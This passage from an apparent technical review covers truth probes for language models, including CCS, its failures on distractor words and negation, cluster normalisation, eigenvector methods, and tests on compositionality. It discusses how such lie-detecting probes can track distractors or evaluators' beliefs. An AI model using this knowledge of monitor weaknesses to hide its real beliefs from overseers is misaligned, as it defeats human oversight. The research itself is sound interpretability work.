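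That explanation doesn't work for the third experiment, in which Alice never gave an opinion on the text being classified. The task was to identify a text's topic. The prompt showed Alice answering several examples correctly, except when the topic was a company, and gave the reason that she dislikes capitalism and always answers those wrongly. When the final text was about a company, almost half of the CCS probes gave the wrong answer Alice would have given. They remained accurate on other topics. PCA and k-means mostly gave the right answer throughout.

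This is the closest any of these experiments comes to finding an evaluation simulator, but the evidence is thin. Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024), in *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, tried the third experiment on three other models and couldn't reproduce the result. CCS was highly accurate on all three. The original researchers also tried to show that CCS could find the mistaken beliefs associated with a political stance. Their probes were inconsistent and had low accuracy, but they still thought their hypothesis was probably right.

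In their last test, Farquhar and colleagues varied the prompt without adding distracting text, using TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. One prompt simply asked whether an answer was true. Another introduced a Professor Smith, who had instructions to read each question literally and avoid myths, and a third gave the same instructions without the professor. In Chinchilla, the probes were more accurate when the prompt included the instructions, with or without the professor, but the differences were less systematic in the other models. Farquhar and colleagues argue that a method for detecting knowledge shouldn't depend on such details. A defender of CCS could reply that the instructions change what the model computes, since Burns and colleagues had warned that CCS needs a model that is actively evaluating whether its input is true.

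### How a probe for "Banana" can be consistent

A reader commenting on the online summary objected that a probe for "Banana" should have a high loss, because both members of a contrast pair end in the same random word and the probe would give them the same value. If p⁺ and p⁻ are both 1, the consistency term is [1 − (1 − 1)]² = 1, its maximum.

The researchers replied that the probe, like the letter-count probe in the earlier proof, detects a combination of the random word and the label. It outputs 1 for a prompt that ends "positive. Banana" or "negative. Shed", and 0 for one that ends "negative. Banana" or "positive. Shed". A Banana review therefore has p⁺ = 1 and p⁻ = 0, and a Shed review has p⁺ = 0 and p⁻ = 1. The loss is zero for both reviews, and the probe's answer depends only on the random word.

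Like the combination in that proof, this one survives normalisation. A stronger normalisation that removed all such combinations would also remove the feature that CCS is meant to find, because that feature is one of them. The intended probe outputs 1 when a positive review is paired with "positive" or a negative review is paired with "negative".

The discussion did not settle whether models generally have directions for such combinations. The researchers said they had seen some in unpublished visualisations. Laurito and colleagues cite a 2024 investigation by Sam Marks as evidence that models do represent such combinations.

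### Sentences and their negations

CCS can fail even without an added distraction. *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (Levinstein and Herrmann, 2023) applied it to LLaMA 30b, Meta's 33-billion-parameter model. The contrast pairs were plain sentences and their negations, such as "The earth orbits the sun" and "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". The average loss was between 0.003 and 0.013, similar to that of a probe that outputs 0.9 and 0.1 on every pair. But accuracy was only 50% to 57%, and 50% is the minimum when researchers choose the better of the two readings.

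At two of the three layers with reported figures, the probes had learned to detect negation. At the last layer, for instance, the average output was 0.97 for sentences without "not" and 0.04 for sentences with it, although about half the sentences in each group were true. At the remaining layer, the probe had found some other feature that identified true sentences no better than negation did.

Normalisation should have prevented the probes from detecting negation. It may have failed because these probes were small neural networks, which can use differences between the two groups other than their average and spread. Levinstein and Herrmann report similar results with a variety of methods, so the type of probe may not be the whole explanation.

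The label-trained probes mentioned earlier, which did badly on negated facts, come from the same study. When most of the training sentences contained no negation, these probes classified only 37% to 41% of the negated facts correctly. A probe that ignored the word "not" would have scored about 18%, so they were partly sensitive to it.

Even a CCS probe that distinguished true statements from false ones wouldn't output the model's credences. Suppose a model has a credence of 0.6 in a statement and 0.4 in its negation. A probe that output those values would have a loss of 0.4² = 0.16. If it output 0.99 and 0.01 instead, its loss would be 0.0001. Levinstein and Herrmann therefore conclude that CCS could at best show which statements a model accepts, not how confident it is in them.

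### Normalising each cluster separately

Laurito and colleagues try to remove prominent distractions before fitting the probe. They average the two activations in each contrast pair, use a clustering algorithm to group pairs with similar averages, and normalise each group separately.

Suppose one number in the activation is 1 for prompts that end "positive. Banana" or "negative. Shed", and 0 for the rest. Half of the "positive" prompts in the dataset end in "Banana", so the number averages 0.5 across the "positive" prompts. Subtracting that average leaves 0.5 or −0.5, which a probe can still use. But if all the Banana prompts are put in one group, the number is 1 for every "positive" prompt in that group, and subtracting the group's average leaves 0. A number that marks right answers still separates them from wrong ones after the subtraction, if "positive" is right for about half the reviews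 in each group.

In Mistral-7B, a model with about seven billion parameters, this made CCS much more accurate when the prompts contained a distraction:

| Prompts | CCS | CCS with cluster normalisation | Probe fitted with labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random words | 53% | 77% | 94% |
| Alice's stated opinion | 56% | 77% | 85% |
| True-or-false question, no instructions | 66% | 65% | 81% |
| Same question, literal instructions | 73% | 74% | 81% |
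| Same question, Professor Smith | 76% | 76% | 81% |

The last three rows come from CommonClaim, another dataset with many questions that invite mistakes. They also provide evidence on the dispute about prompts. If the instructions had led the model to work out more answers, the probe fitted with labels should have improved too. It scored 81% with all three prompts, so the information was about equally easy to decode each time. The instructions seem to have made the truth more prominent, which affects CCS but not a probe fitted with labels.

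Cluster normalisation adds no new logical constraint. It narrows the candidates by assuming that distractions separate the pairs into clusters and that the right answer doesn't. That assumption could easily fail with film reviews. Both members of a pair contain the same review, so the average of their activations could reflect its sentiment. If the positive reviews formed their own cluster, "positive" would be the right answer for every pair in it, and normalisation would erase the feature the researcher is looking for. Laurito and colleagues acknowledge that they rely on the average containing no information about the answer, which they say seems to hold in practice but may need further study.

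### How much the consistency requirement contributes

Burns and colleagues had also tried a method without a consistency requirement. They subtracted one normalised activation from the other in each pair and used PCA to find the direction along which these differences varied most. The method's answers were correct 70.1% of the time, about one percentage point less than CCS. Farquhar and colleagues then compared the two methods' answers question by question. If two methods are each right 80% of the time and make their mistakes independently, they should agree on 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of questions. CCS and PCA always agreed more often than two methods with their accuracies would if their mistakes were independent.

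Farquhar and colleagues take the agreement as a sign that the consistency requirement does little. But we would also expect high agreement if both methods tracked the truth and failed on the same hard questions. More direct evidence came in November 2025, when *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* tested what happens when the CCS loss has only one of its two terms. The model was Llama-2-7b, and each figure is an average over 30 starting points:

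| Dataset | Both terms | Confidence only | Consistency only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 100% | 100% | 66% |
| Spanish–English translations | 99% | 96% | 64% |
| Statements about cities | 99% | 98% | 70% |
| Amazon reviews | 93% | 94% | 67% |
| IMDb film reviews | 87% | 81% | 60% |

Removing the consistency term made little difference on most datasets, while removing the confidence term made the probes much worse. Burns and colleagues had included the confidence term to rule out a probe that outputs 0.5 for everything. Excluding that probe in other ways didn't restore accuracy, so the confidence term must have some other effect.

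A probe gives confident values only when its weighted sums are far from zero, and the easiest way to achieve this is to use a direction along which the activations vary a lot. The confidence term therefore favours prominent features. The consistency term, by contrast, can be satisfied by a direction along which the activations hardly vary. The probe detects almost nothing along such a direction, so it outputs about 0.5 for both members of every pair, and these values sum to 1.

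Requiring consistency can still help, however. The probes above read the activation at the answer word. When the experimenters used the full stop after it instead, PCA scored only 51% on statements about cities, 53% on Amazon reviews and 56% on comparisons. CCS scored between 92% and 98% on the same datasets. PCA had probably found a prominent feature unrelated to the answer, which the consistency requirement helped CCS avoid.

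The proposed remedy is to look for directions along which the two members of a pair are opposite relative to how much the activations vary. Let X⁺ and X⁻ be tables with one row for each pair, containing the normalised activations of its positive and negative members. One version of the method solves

(X⁺ᵀX⁻ + X⁻ᵀX⁺)v = νv

for directions v and their eigenvalues ν. If v has length 1, then ν is twice the sum, over all pairs, of (v·x⁺)(v·x⁻). A pair with values of 2 and −2 along v contributes −4 to that sum, a pair with 0.1 and −0.1 contributes −0.01, and a pair with 2 and 2 contributes +4. The most negative eigenvalue therefore belongs to the direction along which the pairs are most strongly opposed.

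This version still favours prominent features, since values of 2 and −2 count for far more than 0.1 and −0.1. A second version removes that advantage by dividing by the total variation, and it did about as well on most datasets. So for these datasets, structure was often enough to find the truth without an extra preference for prominent features. But the researchers had designed the contrast pairs to differ mainly in whether they were true, which already excluded many rival features.

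The eigenvalues also help to explain why CCS is sometimes unreliable. On statements about cities, all 30 starting points led to almost the same accuracy. On SNLI, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, accuracy averaged 71% with a standard deviation of 14 points. One eigenvalue stood out clearly from the rest where CCS was reliable, but several were of similar size where it wasn't. Similar sizes mean that the pairs differed in more than one way, so training could arrive at different features.

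One example is COPA, a dataset of questions about causes and effects, such as whether guests whose host served them dinner were more likely to be gracious or to go hungry. Two eigenvalues stood out. The direction with the larger one did no better than guessing. The experimenters read the examples with the most extreme values and found that this direction separated pleasant outcomes from unpleasant ones. The second direction gave the right answer 70% of the time, slightly better than the best of the 30 CCS probes.

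This partly supports the defence that researchers could list the few consistent features and choose between them. On COPA the list was short and probably included the truth. But the experimenters needed the right answers to identify the second direction as the one they wanted. Reading extreme examples was useful for identifying the first direction because anyone can recognise a pleasant outcome. This method would help less with a feature for what human evaluators believe, because its extreme examples would look like clear truths and clear falsehoods.

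When the experimenters combined true and false statements about cities with their negations, they found three perpendicular directions. One separated true statements from false ones, and another separated sentences with "not" from those without. The third showed whether the statement without "not" was true. It has the same value for "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France", so averaging the two activations wouldn't remove it. If this direction were prominent enough to determine the clusters in cluster normalisation, the method could remove the information that separates true statements from false ones.

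### Comparing opposite statements

Polarity-aware CCS applies the consistency requirement to opposite statements as well as to opposite answers. Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal (2026), in *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models*, use it to check whether a probe treats such statements as opposites. Each example pairs a harmful statement, such as a stereotype about a group, with a safe one that contradicts it. They fit an ordinary CCS probe and record four values: a and b for the safe statement followed by "Yes" and by "No", and c and d for the harmful statement followed by "Yes" and by "No".

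If the probe treats the statements as opposites, agreeing with the safe one should get about the same value as rejecting the harmful one, so a should be close to d and b close to c. The first metric, polar consistency, measures how far the probe is from this:

PC = ½[(a − d)² + (b − c)²] × sign(a − c) × sign(d − b)

The signs make the result negative if the probe prefers the safe statement when it compares the "Yes" texts but the harmful one when it compares the "No" texts, or the reverse. The second metric, the contradiction index, is high when the probe accepts both statements or rejects both:

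CI = ac + bd

For both metrics, a small positive value is good. Sadiekh and colleagues give a hypothetical example in which a = 0.92, b = 0.08, c = 0.11 and d = 0.89, so PC is about 0.001 and CI is 0.17. With a = 0.74, b = 0.26, c = 0.84 and d = 0.46, the probe gives a high value to both "Yes" texts, PC is −0.21 and CI is 0.74.

The researchers applied the metrics to 16 models with between 110 million and nine billion parameters. As a control, they replaced the word "not" with the meaningless string "ttt". In the larger models, this changed PC by 0.274 and CI by 0.322 on average. PC and CI differed much less, by 0.030 and 0.073, between two sets of meaningful pairs, one using only "not" and the other also using rephrased opposites. The probes were therefore responding to more than the position of a word in the sentence. But the comparison included only results where the probe separated harmful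 from safe statements with at least 62.5% accuracy, and the researchers needed labels to measure that accuracy. Even in the larger models, probes reached 75% accuracy in just 28% of layers.

The metrics add a structural check, but they don't affect which probe CCS finds or show whether it favours the safe or the harmful statements. Both formulas give the same result if we swap the values for the safe and harmful statements (a with c, and b with d). A probe that accepts every stereotype and rejects every correction can therefore score as well as one that does the opposite. Sadiekh and colleagues use a separate accuracy score, based on their labels, to tell these probes apart. That score still can't show whether the probe tracks what the model takes to be true or what most people consider acceptable to say, because the safe statement in each pair is usually both.

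## Truth probes tested on negation, conjunction and context

CCS finds a probe by its structure, and researchers then need labels to learn what they have found. They can also start with the labels, fitting a probe to labelled statements and then testing whether it treats "not", "and" and "or" as logic requires. The labels show which side of the probe means "true", but the probe may still be detecting something that accompanies truth in simple sentences rather than truth itself.

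### From labelled statements to a truth direction

The researcher collects statements such as "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Australia", labels each one as true or false, and runs it through the model. She records the activation at the last token, usually the full stop, where attention can gather information from the whole sentence. Then she fits a linear probe to predict the labels from these activations. In one simple method, the truth direction is the average activation of the true statements minus that of the false ones. She keeps the probe fixed and applies it to new sentences, such as negations, compounds of two statements, or statements that follow other text.

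Testing a probe on negated statements can reveal a flaw that simple statements don't. Suppose the probe detects only whether a city and a country go together, as "Paris" and "France" do. It sorts simple statements perfectly but gets negated ones backwards, giving a high value to "Paris is not in France" and a low one to "Paris is not in Australia".

The same probe could do well on compounds. Suppose it gives 1 to a pair of places that go together and 0 to any other pair, and scores a compound by averaging its two parts. True conjunctions then score 1, and false ones score 0.5 or 0. True disjunctions score 1 or 0.5, and false ones score 0. The probe ranks true statements above false ones within each group, even though it ignores the words "and" and "or". To detect this, the researcher has to compare conjunctions with disjunctions. For example, the probe gives 0.5 to both "Lima is in Peru and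 Oslo is in Chile", which is false, and "Lima is in Peru or Oslo is in Chile", which is true.

### Good rankings that break the rules

Researchers usually score these tests with AUROC, the share of all pairs of one true and one false statement in which the true one gets the higher value. Guessing gives 0.5, a perfect ranking gives 1, and a perfectly reversed ranking gives 0. AUROC doesn't measure whether the values fit together, as two invented probes show:

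| Statement | Correct label | First probe | Second probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lima is in Peru | true | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| Oslo is in Chile | false | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| Lima is in Peru **and** Oslo is in Chile | false | 0.45 | 0.08 |
| Lima is in Peru **or** Oslo is in Chile | true | 0.90 | 0.82 |

The first probe ranks both true statements above both false ones, so its AUROC is 1. With a cutoff of 0.5, it also classifies all four correctly. But it gives the conjunction 0.45 and "Oslo is in Chile" 0.20, although the conjunction can't be true unless Oslo is in Chile. The probabilities of "A and B" and "A or B" should also have the same sum as those of A and B, but the first sum is 0.45 + 0.90 = 1.35 and the second is 0.70 + 0.20 = 0.90.

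The second probe satisfies both rules, since 0.08 + 0.82 = 0.10 + 0.80, but it is wrong about both Lima and Oslo. Its AUROC is still 0.75. Swapping which of the two simple statements is true doesn't change the truth of either compound, so the probe still gets the compounds right.

Turning the values into yes–no verdicts can also create an inconsistency. If a model assigns a credence of 0.7 to each of two unrelated statements, its credence in their conjunction should be about 0.49. With a cutoff of 0.5, the researcher would count the model as accepting both statements but rejecting their conjunction, although its credences are coherent. She therefore needs separate scores for accuracy, ranking and how far the values depart from the rules of probability.

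### Eight Llama models

In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) fitted four kinds of probe to simple statements on six topics, such as cities, inventors and chemical symbols, then tested them on the negated versions of the same statements. They counted a probe as successful on a topic if its AUROC was above 0.5.

In Llama-2-7B and its chat version, the probes failed on all six topics. They succeeded on four topics in the 13B Llama 2 models and the 8B Llama 3.1 models, on five in Llama-3.1-70B, and on all six in the instruction-tuned version of Llama-3.1-70B. From Llama-2-13B-Chat upwards, the kind of probe made almost no difference. Bao and colleagues therefore think probes fail on negation because weaker models lack a consistent truth direction, and they dispute the view that poor probing methods are the cause.

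A control experiment supports part of this. Probes fitted to an untrained Llama-3.1-8B scored between 0.50 and 0.58 on new statements about animals, compared with 1.0 for the trained model, so the probes weren't creating the distinction themselves. But the success criterion is lenient. A probe with an AUROC of 0.55 would pass, although it ranks nearly half the pairs in the wrong order. The eight models also differ in both training data and capability, so comparing them can't show which matters.

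The researchers tested conjunctions and disjunctions in Llama-3.1-8B only. All four kinds of probe succeeded on both, but did worse on disjunctions for three of the topics. Because the score for each connective came from a separate set of sentences, a probe that averaged the values of a sentence's two parts could have passed both tests. The scores also don't show whether a conjunction ever got a higher value than one of its parts.

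The probes fitted to simple statements also worked on answers to questions. For each trivia question in the TriviaQA dataset, Bao and colleagues sampled 20 answers from Llama-3.1-8B, and 55.3% of the answers were right. The probe accepted about 80% of the answers, and 64.1% of those were right. These figures imply that about 20% of the rejected answers were right, and that the probe rejected a little over a third of the wrong ones. The probe is therefore useful for filtering answers but far from a reliable lie detector. Bao and colleagues say their probes probably detect an overlap between objective facts and what people widely accept, so the results don't rule out an evaluation simulator.

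### How negation changes with depth

The results above come from one layer of each model. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) fitted probes at every layer of four models with two to nine billion parameters. Their main results are for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has 32 layers.

By layer 4, a probe fitted to statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" separated true from false in new statements of that kind almost perfectly. Between layers 4 and 10, the same probe had an AUROC close to 0 on negated statements. In the middle layers, it began to classify both kinds correctly.

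Two numbers in the activation are enough to reproduce this pattern. Let the first be g for a true sentence and −g for a false one. Let the second be q if the sentence would be true without "not", and −q if it would be false. For a simple statement, both numbers depend on whether it is true. The difference between the average true and false activations therefore points along (g, q), and a probe that uses this direction multiplies the first number by g and the second by q, then adds the results:

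- true simple statement: g² + q²
- false simple statement: −(g² + q²)
- true negated statement: g² − q²
- false negated statement: −(g² − q²)

With g = 1 and q = 2, true simple statements score 5 and false ones −5, but true negated statements score −3 and false ones 3, so the probe misclassifies every negated statement. With g = q, every negated statement scores 0, and with g = 2 and q = 1 the probe classifies all the statements correctly. Its accuracy on simple statements is perfect in all three cases.

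In 2024, Bürger and colleagues proposed that models represent truth in a plane spanned by two directions, a general truth direction and one that reverses under negation. Poulis and colleagues measured how much of the truth-related variation each direction explained at different layers. At layer 7, the direction that reverses explained about 0.38 and the general direction about 0.1. At layer 12 they explained about 0.33 each, and in later layers the general direction dominated. Bürger and colleagues had examined layer 12, so Poulis and colleagues think the earlier study observed an intermediate stage of the model's processing rather than a fixed property of truth directions.

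A researcher who looked only at layer 7 might conclude that the model contradicts itself about every negated sentence, when it has not yet finished processing "not" at that layer. She could avoid the mistake here because she had labels showing which sentences were true. Without labels, she would need another reason to trust one layer over another.

### Counting cities

Poulis and colleagues also made the statements harder without requiring new facts. The simplest statements placed one city in a country. Others negated such a statement, joined two with "and", or gave the number of cities in a list that were in a particular country, as in "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany: Rome, Lima, Munich, Oslo, Dortmund."

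The probe fitted to single cities also worked on negations and conjunctions in later layers. It worked on lists of two, perhaps because the model could check each city without counting. On longer lists its performance dropped sharply, in some cases to chance. Fitting the probe to counting sentences with two cities didn't help much, as it reached an AUROC of only 0.57 on lists of five. A probe fitted to lists of five reached 0.82 on new lists of five. So the activations contained some information about whether the count was right, but not along the direction that worked for two cities.

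This is a failure of uniformity, the standard that requires one decoding scheme to work across subjects. The scheme stopped working when the model had to combine facts that it represented correctly one at a time. Similarly, probes fitted to equations with one operation, such as 37 + 15 = 52, did much worse on equations with two operations and worse still on equations with three. The harder sentences were also longer, so length may account for some of the decline.

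### The effect of an instruction

In most of these experiments, the model reads a statement on its own. Poulis and colleagues repeated theirs with the question "Is the following correct?" in front of each statement. For single facts, negations and conjunctions, the truth direction found with the question was almost perpendicular to the one found without it in the early and middle layers. Directions found with differently worded instructions were close to one another.

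At layer 25, the instruction raised the average AUROC of a probe fitted to one-operation arithmetic from 0.96 to 1.0 on single facts, negations and conjunctions. A probe fitted to two-operation equations transferred weakly to the same sentences without the instruction, but reached an AUROC of 0.96 with it. The probes still did poorly on counting longer lists. The model may evaluate a statement more fully, or more uniformly, when instructed to. So if a probe fitted to bare statements gives inconsistent values when the model is answering a question, the change of prompt may be the cause.

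### What comes before the statement

We want beliefs to depend on context to some extent. Someone who reads "This metal is iron" should become more confident in "This metal attracts magnets", but an unrelated sentence about opera should make no difference. In a 2025 experiment that Poulis and colleagues discuss, Schouten and colleagues tested whether truth probes respond to context in this way. They placed a premise before a statement that it supported or contradicted, and compared the probe's value for the statement with and without the premise.

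One probe for Llama-2-7b, fitted to science questions without premises, was 93% accurate. Its average value was 0.50 for statements on their own, 0.78 after a supporting premise and 0.24 after a contradicting one. But an unrelated premise changed its values about 90% as much as a relevant one, and random characters changed them slightly more than a relevant one. Fitting the probe to statements with premises roughly halved the effect of random characters and reduced the effect of unrelated premises by about a third.

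AUROC can miss this kind of error. Suppose an unrelated sentence raises every value by 0.2, moving a true statement from 0.7 to 0.9 and its false negation from 0.3 to 0.5. The ranking, and so the AUROC, is unchanged, but the two values now sum to 1.4 instead of 1. This may be why Bao and colleagues found that their probes did equally well on multiple-choice questions when three of the five worked examples in the prompt were wrong. The probes could still rank right answers above wrong ones even if their values had become incoherent.

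Schouten and colleagues also tested prompts that deny a premise. Suppose a prompt includes a denial that metals conduct electricity. A model that accepts the prompt should then assign a lower probability to the claim that iron conducts electricity, while a model that relies on its own knowledge should ignore the denial. One probe can't meet both expectations, so the researchers measured departures from each. In the later layers of the language model OLMo-7B, the instruction-tuned version tended more than the original to accept what the prompt asserted. A truth probe may therefore measure what is true according to the prompt, the same problem as in the earlier example of a character who thinks the Earth is flat.

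The experimenters then moved Llama-2-13b's activations for the premise along the probe's direction, from true towards false. The probe's values fell by up to about ten percentage points for statements that the premise supported, and rose for statements that it contradicted. The model therefore uses something along this direction when it relates one sentence to another. But the experimenters measured the effect with a probe for the same direction, so the result doesn't show that moving the activations would change the model's output.

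### Treating made-up statements as true

A statement can also be neither true nor false of the real world. Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025) tested two kinds of such statements in *Representational and Behavioral Stability of Truth in Large Language Models*. "The city of Bikini Bottom is located in the Pacific Ocean" comes from well-known fiction, while "The city of Norminsk is located in Jamoates" uses invented names that the models had presumably never seen. They asked how many true statements a model would stop counting as true if one of these kinds were also treated as true.

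They did this in two ways for 16 models. For the probe, they changed the labels of the invented statements to "true", fitted it again, and counted the true statements that it had accepted before and now rejected. For the model's own answers, they put 100 of the invented statements in front of a question asking whether a real statement was true, false or neither. They call a lost true statement a retraction. The figures are percentages of all the true statements tested:

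| Subject | Probe, invented names | Probe, fiction | Answers, invented names | Answers, fiction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locations of cities | 2.1% | 0.4% | 36.3% | 26.1% |
| Uses of medicines | 4.5% | 0.6% | 27.1% | 24.6% |
| Definitions of words | 32.7% | 4.1% | 21.4% | 18.4% |

Invented names caused more retractions than fiction did in every comparison. Dies and colleagues conclude that the stability of a model's beliefs depends on how familiar the content is. They take their idea of stability from the philosopher Hannes Leitgeb, who holds that a rational person's beliefs should survive small, justified changes in the evidence.

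The probe figures measure how far the boundary between "true" and "not true" moves when the researcher changes the labels. They don't show beliefs changing, because the model's activations stayed the same throughout. The size of the movement may depend partly on how many labels she changes. The full dataset on words contains 3,500 statements with invented names, compared with 2,469 true ones and 2,448 from fiction. The invented group is also larger for cities and medicines. The experiment on the models' answers used 100 statements with invented names and 100 from fiction, and the gap between the results for the two groups was proportionally much smaller.

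The order of the subjects also reverses, with words the least stable for the probe but the most stable for the models' answers. Dies and colleagues suggest that this is partly because a model can only retract what it had accepted. The models had accepted about 61% of the true statements about cities, 41% about medicines and 40% about words, and they retracted roughly 59%, 66% and 53% of those, respectively. Words are still the most stable by this measure, so the different starting points don't explain the whole reversal. The experiment also had no comparison with 100 ordinary, unrelated sentences, which might have disrupted the answers too. It therefore gives only limited support to the idea that an unstable probe reading predicts unstable behaviour.

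### False and impossible statements

A coherent system can have some credence in "Paris is in Australia", which is false but could have been true. The probability axioms require it to give exactly 0 to "This shape is both a perfect square and a perfect circle", which could not have been true. In *When Language Describes the Impossible*, Lee (2026) looked for signs of this second kind of falsehood in Gemma 3 4B, a small model from Google.

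The study used 85 prompts based on 17 contradictions, paradoxes and puzzles, each with several rewordings and a coherent counterpart. A probe tested on puzzles that weren't used to fit it distinguished the coherent prompts from the rest with a balanced accuracy of 0.79, where guessing gives 0.5. The model's own answers distinguished them less well, since it called 58 of the 85 prompts paradoxes, including 8 of the 17 coherent ones. Because the study didn't compare these prompts with ordinary falsehoods, such as the one about Paris, it doesn't show whether the model represents falsehood and impossibility differently, or whether a truth probe would give contradictions the low values that logic requires. Lee presents the work as exploratory, and with such a small sample from one model, accidents of wording could have affected the result considerably.

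Brown University's *Do AI language models ‘understand’ the real world?* (2026) describes a related experiment, in which researchers compared several models' activations for commonplace, improbable and impossible sentences. According to the university's headline, the models understand the real world on a basic level. Telling these categories apart is a much weaker achievement than giving a contradiction the truth value that follows from its parts.

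### Three explanations of an inconsistent reading

Suppose a probe gives high values to "Munich is in Germany" and "Dortmund is in Germany", low values to the same claim about Rome, Lima and Oslo, and a low value to "Exactly two of these five cities are in Germany". The probe may be measuring the model's representation of the last sentence incorrectly. The model may not have worked out whether that sentence is true. Or the model may have inconsistent beliefs, because it believes the facts that make the sentence true but also believes the sentence is false.

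To test for a misreading, the researcher can fit a new probe to labelled counting sentences and try it on lists of cities it hasn't seen. If the new probe is accurate, the information was there and the old probe failed to detect it. She should also try other layers, since a reading that is backwards at layer 7 may be right at layer 20. A control with random labels would help show that the new probe isn't computing the answer itself. In the counting experiment, a new probe raised the AUROC from 0.57 to 0.82, so the low score was at least partly due to the old probe.

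If no probe beats chance on the longer sentence and the model's own answers are also guesses, the model probably has not done the counting. She could let it write out each city's country before it answers. If the answer and the probe's reading then both become correct, the model had the facts but lacked the steps needed to combine them. That is a limit on its reasoning, and calling the earlier reading a false belief would be misleading.

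A model with an inconsistent belief should instead reject the longer sentence confidently, in several wordings and even with room to reason, while still placing each city correctly. It would also act on the rejection, for instance by refusing to book a tour that needs two German cities. Editing the internal state for the longer sentence towards "true" should then change that decision. Researchers could also edit the state for "Munich is in Germany" and see whether the model's view of the longer sentence changes. If it doesn't, the model may store the two separately, like the networks that learned every transition in their world without learning what the transitions implied together. Researchers could check whether these tests give the right diagnosis by running them on a model trained to hold a known false belief.

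The diagnosis can't go this far in the counting experiment, because Poulis and colleagues didn't examine the models' answers. Even examining them wouldn't always settle the matter. They cite a 2023 study by Kevin Liu and others in which truth probes disagreed with models' answers, and the probes were often better calibrated when the model was uncertain. A mismatch can therefore arise when the model turns its internal state into an answer, even if the state itself is consistent.

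## Testing whether representations are built from parts

A truth probe computes a single number from the representation of a whole sentence, so it doesn't show how the network represents what the sentence says. "The doctor treats the nurse" and "The nurse treats the doctor" contain the same words, and a network that represented only which words were present would represent both sentences identically. Tests of compositionality check whether a network builds its representation of a whole from reusable parts, and tests of binding check whether it records which part fills which role.

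### How well parts explain the whole

Andreas (2019), in *Measuring Compositionality in Representation Learning*, turned the first of these questions into a number, the tree reconstruction error. The researcher must already know how each input divides into parts, such as "blue square" into "blue" and "square". She chooses a rule for combining two vectors, such as addition, and a distance δ between vectors. An optimiser then looks for one vector per part, so that the combinations come as close as possible to the vectors the network produces. If f(x) is the network's representation of x and f̂(x) is the best reconstruction from parts, the error over n inputs is

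TRE = (1/n) Σ δ(f(xᵢ), f̂(xᵢ)).

For simplicity, this example uses single numbers instead of vectors. A network represents "red circle" as 3, "red square" as 5, "blue circle" as 6 and "blue square" as 8. If red is 0, blue is 3, circle is 3 and square is 5, adding the color and shape values reproduces all four numbers, so the error is 0. If the network represented "blue square" as 9 instead, no choice of values would fit exactly, and the best values would be off by 0.25 on average.

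Andreas tried the measure on vectors for two-word phrases, modeling each as the sum of vectors for its parts. Phrases that mean what their words suggest, such as "research project", had the lowest errors, and idioms such as "nest egg" had the highest. The error correlated modestly (−0.34) with people's ratings of how much each phrase's meaning follows from its words.

The result depends heavily on the rule for combining parts. If no two inputs have the same breakdown into parts, an unrestricted rule always gives an error of zero, because we can define the combination of "blue" and "square" as whatever vector the network has for "blue square". Unrestricted alignment maps have the same problem, and the remedy in both cases is to limit the allowed rules or maps in advance. *Are Representations Built from the Ground Up?* (2022) applies the measure to language models by taking the vectors for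 the parts from the model and searching for the best rule within a chosen class.

A network that has learned nothing can also score perfectly. If it represents every input as the same vector v, we can assign v/2 to every part, and any two parts will add up to v. Something similar happened when Andreas trained 100 pairs of networks. In each pair, a speaker network described two objects to a listener network in a code that developed during training. Pairs with more compositional codes showed a smaller drop in performance on new objects, but they also tended to do worse overall, largely because some speakers sent the same message whatever the objects were. A low reconstruction error also wasn't necessary for handling new objects, since two codes with errors of 4.30 and 2.96 led to almost the same reward on them, 0.61 and 0.59.

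### When effects add up

Another approach is to change the parts and see whether their effects on the output add up. Ma, Mei and Sala (2026), in *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, took the 16 most active features that a sparse autoencoder found for a prompt. They kept some, removed the rest, and measured a response such as the model's preference for the correct form of a verb. Their first-order residual is the share of the variation in this response that can't be explained by giving each feature a fixed effect and adding the effects together. It runs from 0, when individual effects explain all the variation, to 1, when they explain none of it.

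Two features have four combinations. If the response is 0 with neither feature, 1 with one and 2 with both, the residual is 0. If the response is 1 with both features and 0 otherwise, no pair of fixed effects fits, and the residual is 1/3.

Ma and colleagues tested six behaviours in each of three models. As a comparison, they rotated the features at random within the space they span, which leaves their total contribution unchanged. The learned features had a lower median residual than the rotated ones in all 18 cases, for example 0.02 compared with 0.12 for verb agreement in Mistral-7B. So the learned features divide the activation into parts whose effects are closer to additive than those of an arbitrary division. But individual effects never explained everything, and adding a term for each pair of features improved the predictions in every case.

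A low residual is useful for predicting the result of several edits, but it isn't a sign that the network represents roles. For example, one feature might mark the doctor as coming first in the sentence, and another might mark the sentence as passive. The doctor treats the nurse when exactly one of these features is present, as in "The doctor treats the nurse" and "The nurse is treated by the doctor". A network that always gets this right responds with 1 to those two combinations and 0 to the other two, which gives it a first-order residual of 1, the worst possible score.

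### Why adding concepts loses the roles

Adding word vectors loses the order of the words. If "doctor" is (1, 0), "nurse" is (0, 1) and "treats" is (1, 1), then "doctor treats nurse" and "nurse treats doctor" both add up to (2, 2). Other vectors would have the same problem, because the order of addition doesn't change the sum. Adding a vector for the role of agent (the one who acts) and another for the role of patient (the one acted on) doesn't help either, since both sentences contain one of each.

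Tensor-product binding, which the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky proposed in 1990, multiplies before it adds. Let "agent" be (1, 0) and "patient" be (0, 1). We multiply each number in the entity's vector by each number in the role's vector, which gives four numbers:

- doctor as agent: (1·1, 1·0, 0·1, 0·0) = (1, 0, 0, 0)
- nurse as patient: (0·0, 0·1, 1·0, 1·1) = (0, 0, 0, 1)
- nurse as agent: (0·1, 0·0, 1·1, 1·0) = (0, 0, 1, 0)
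- doctor as patient: (1·0, 1·1, 0·0, 0·1) = (0, 1, 0, 0)

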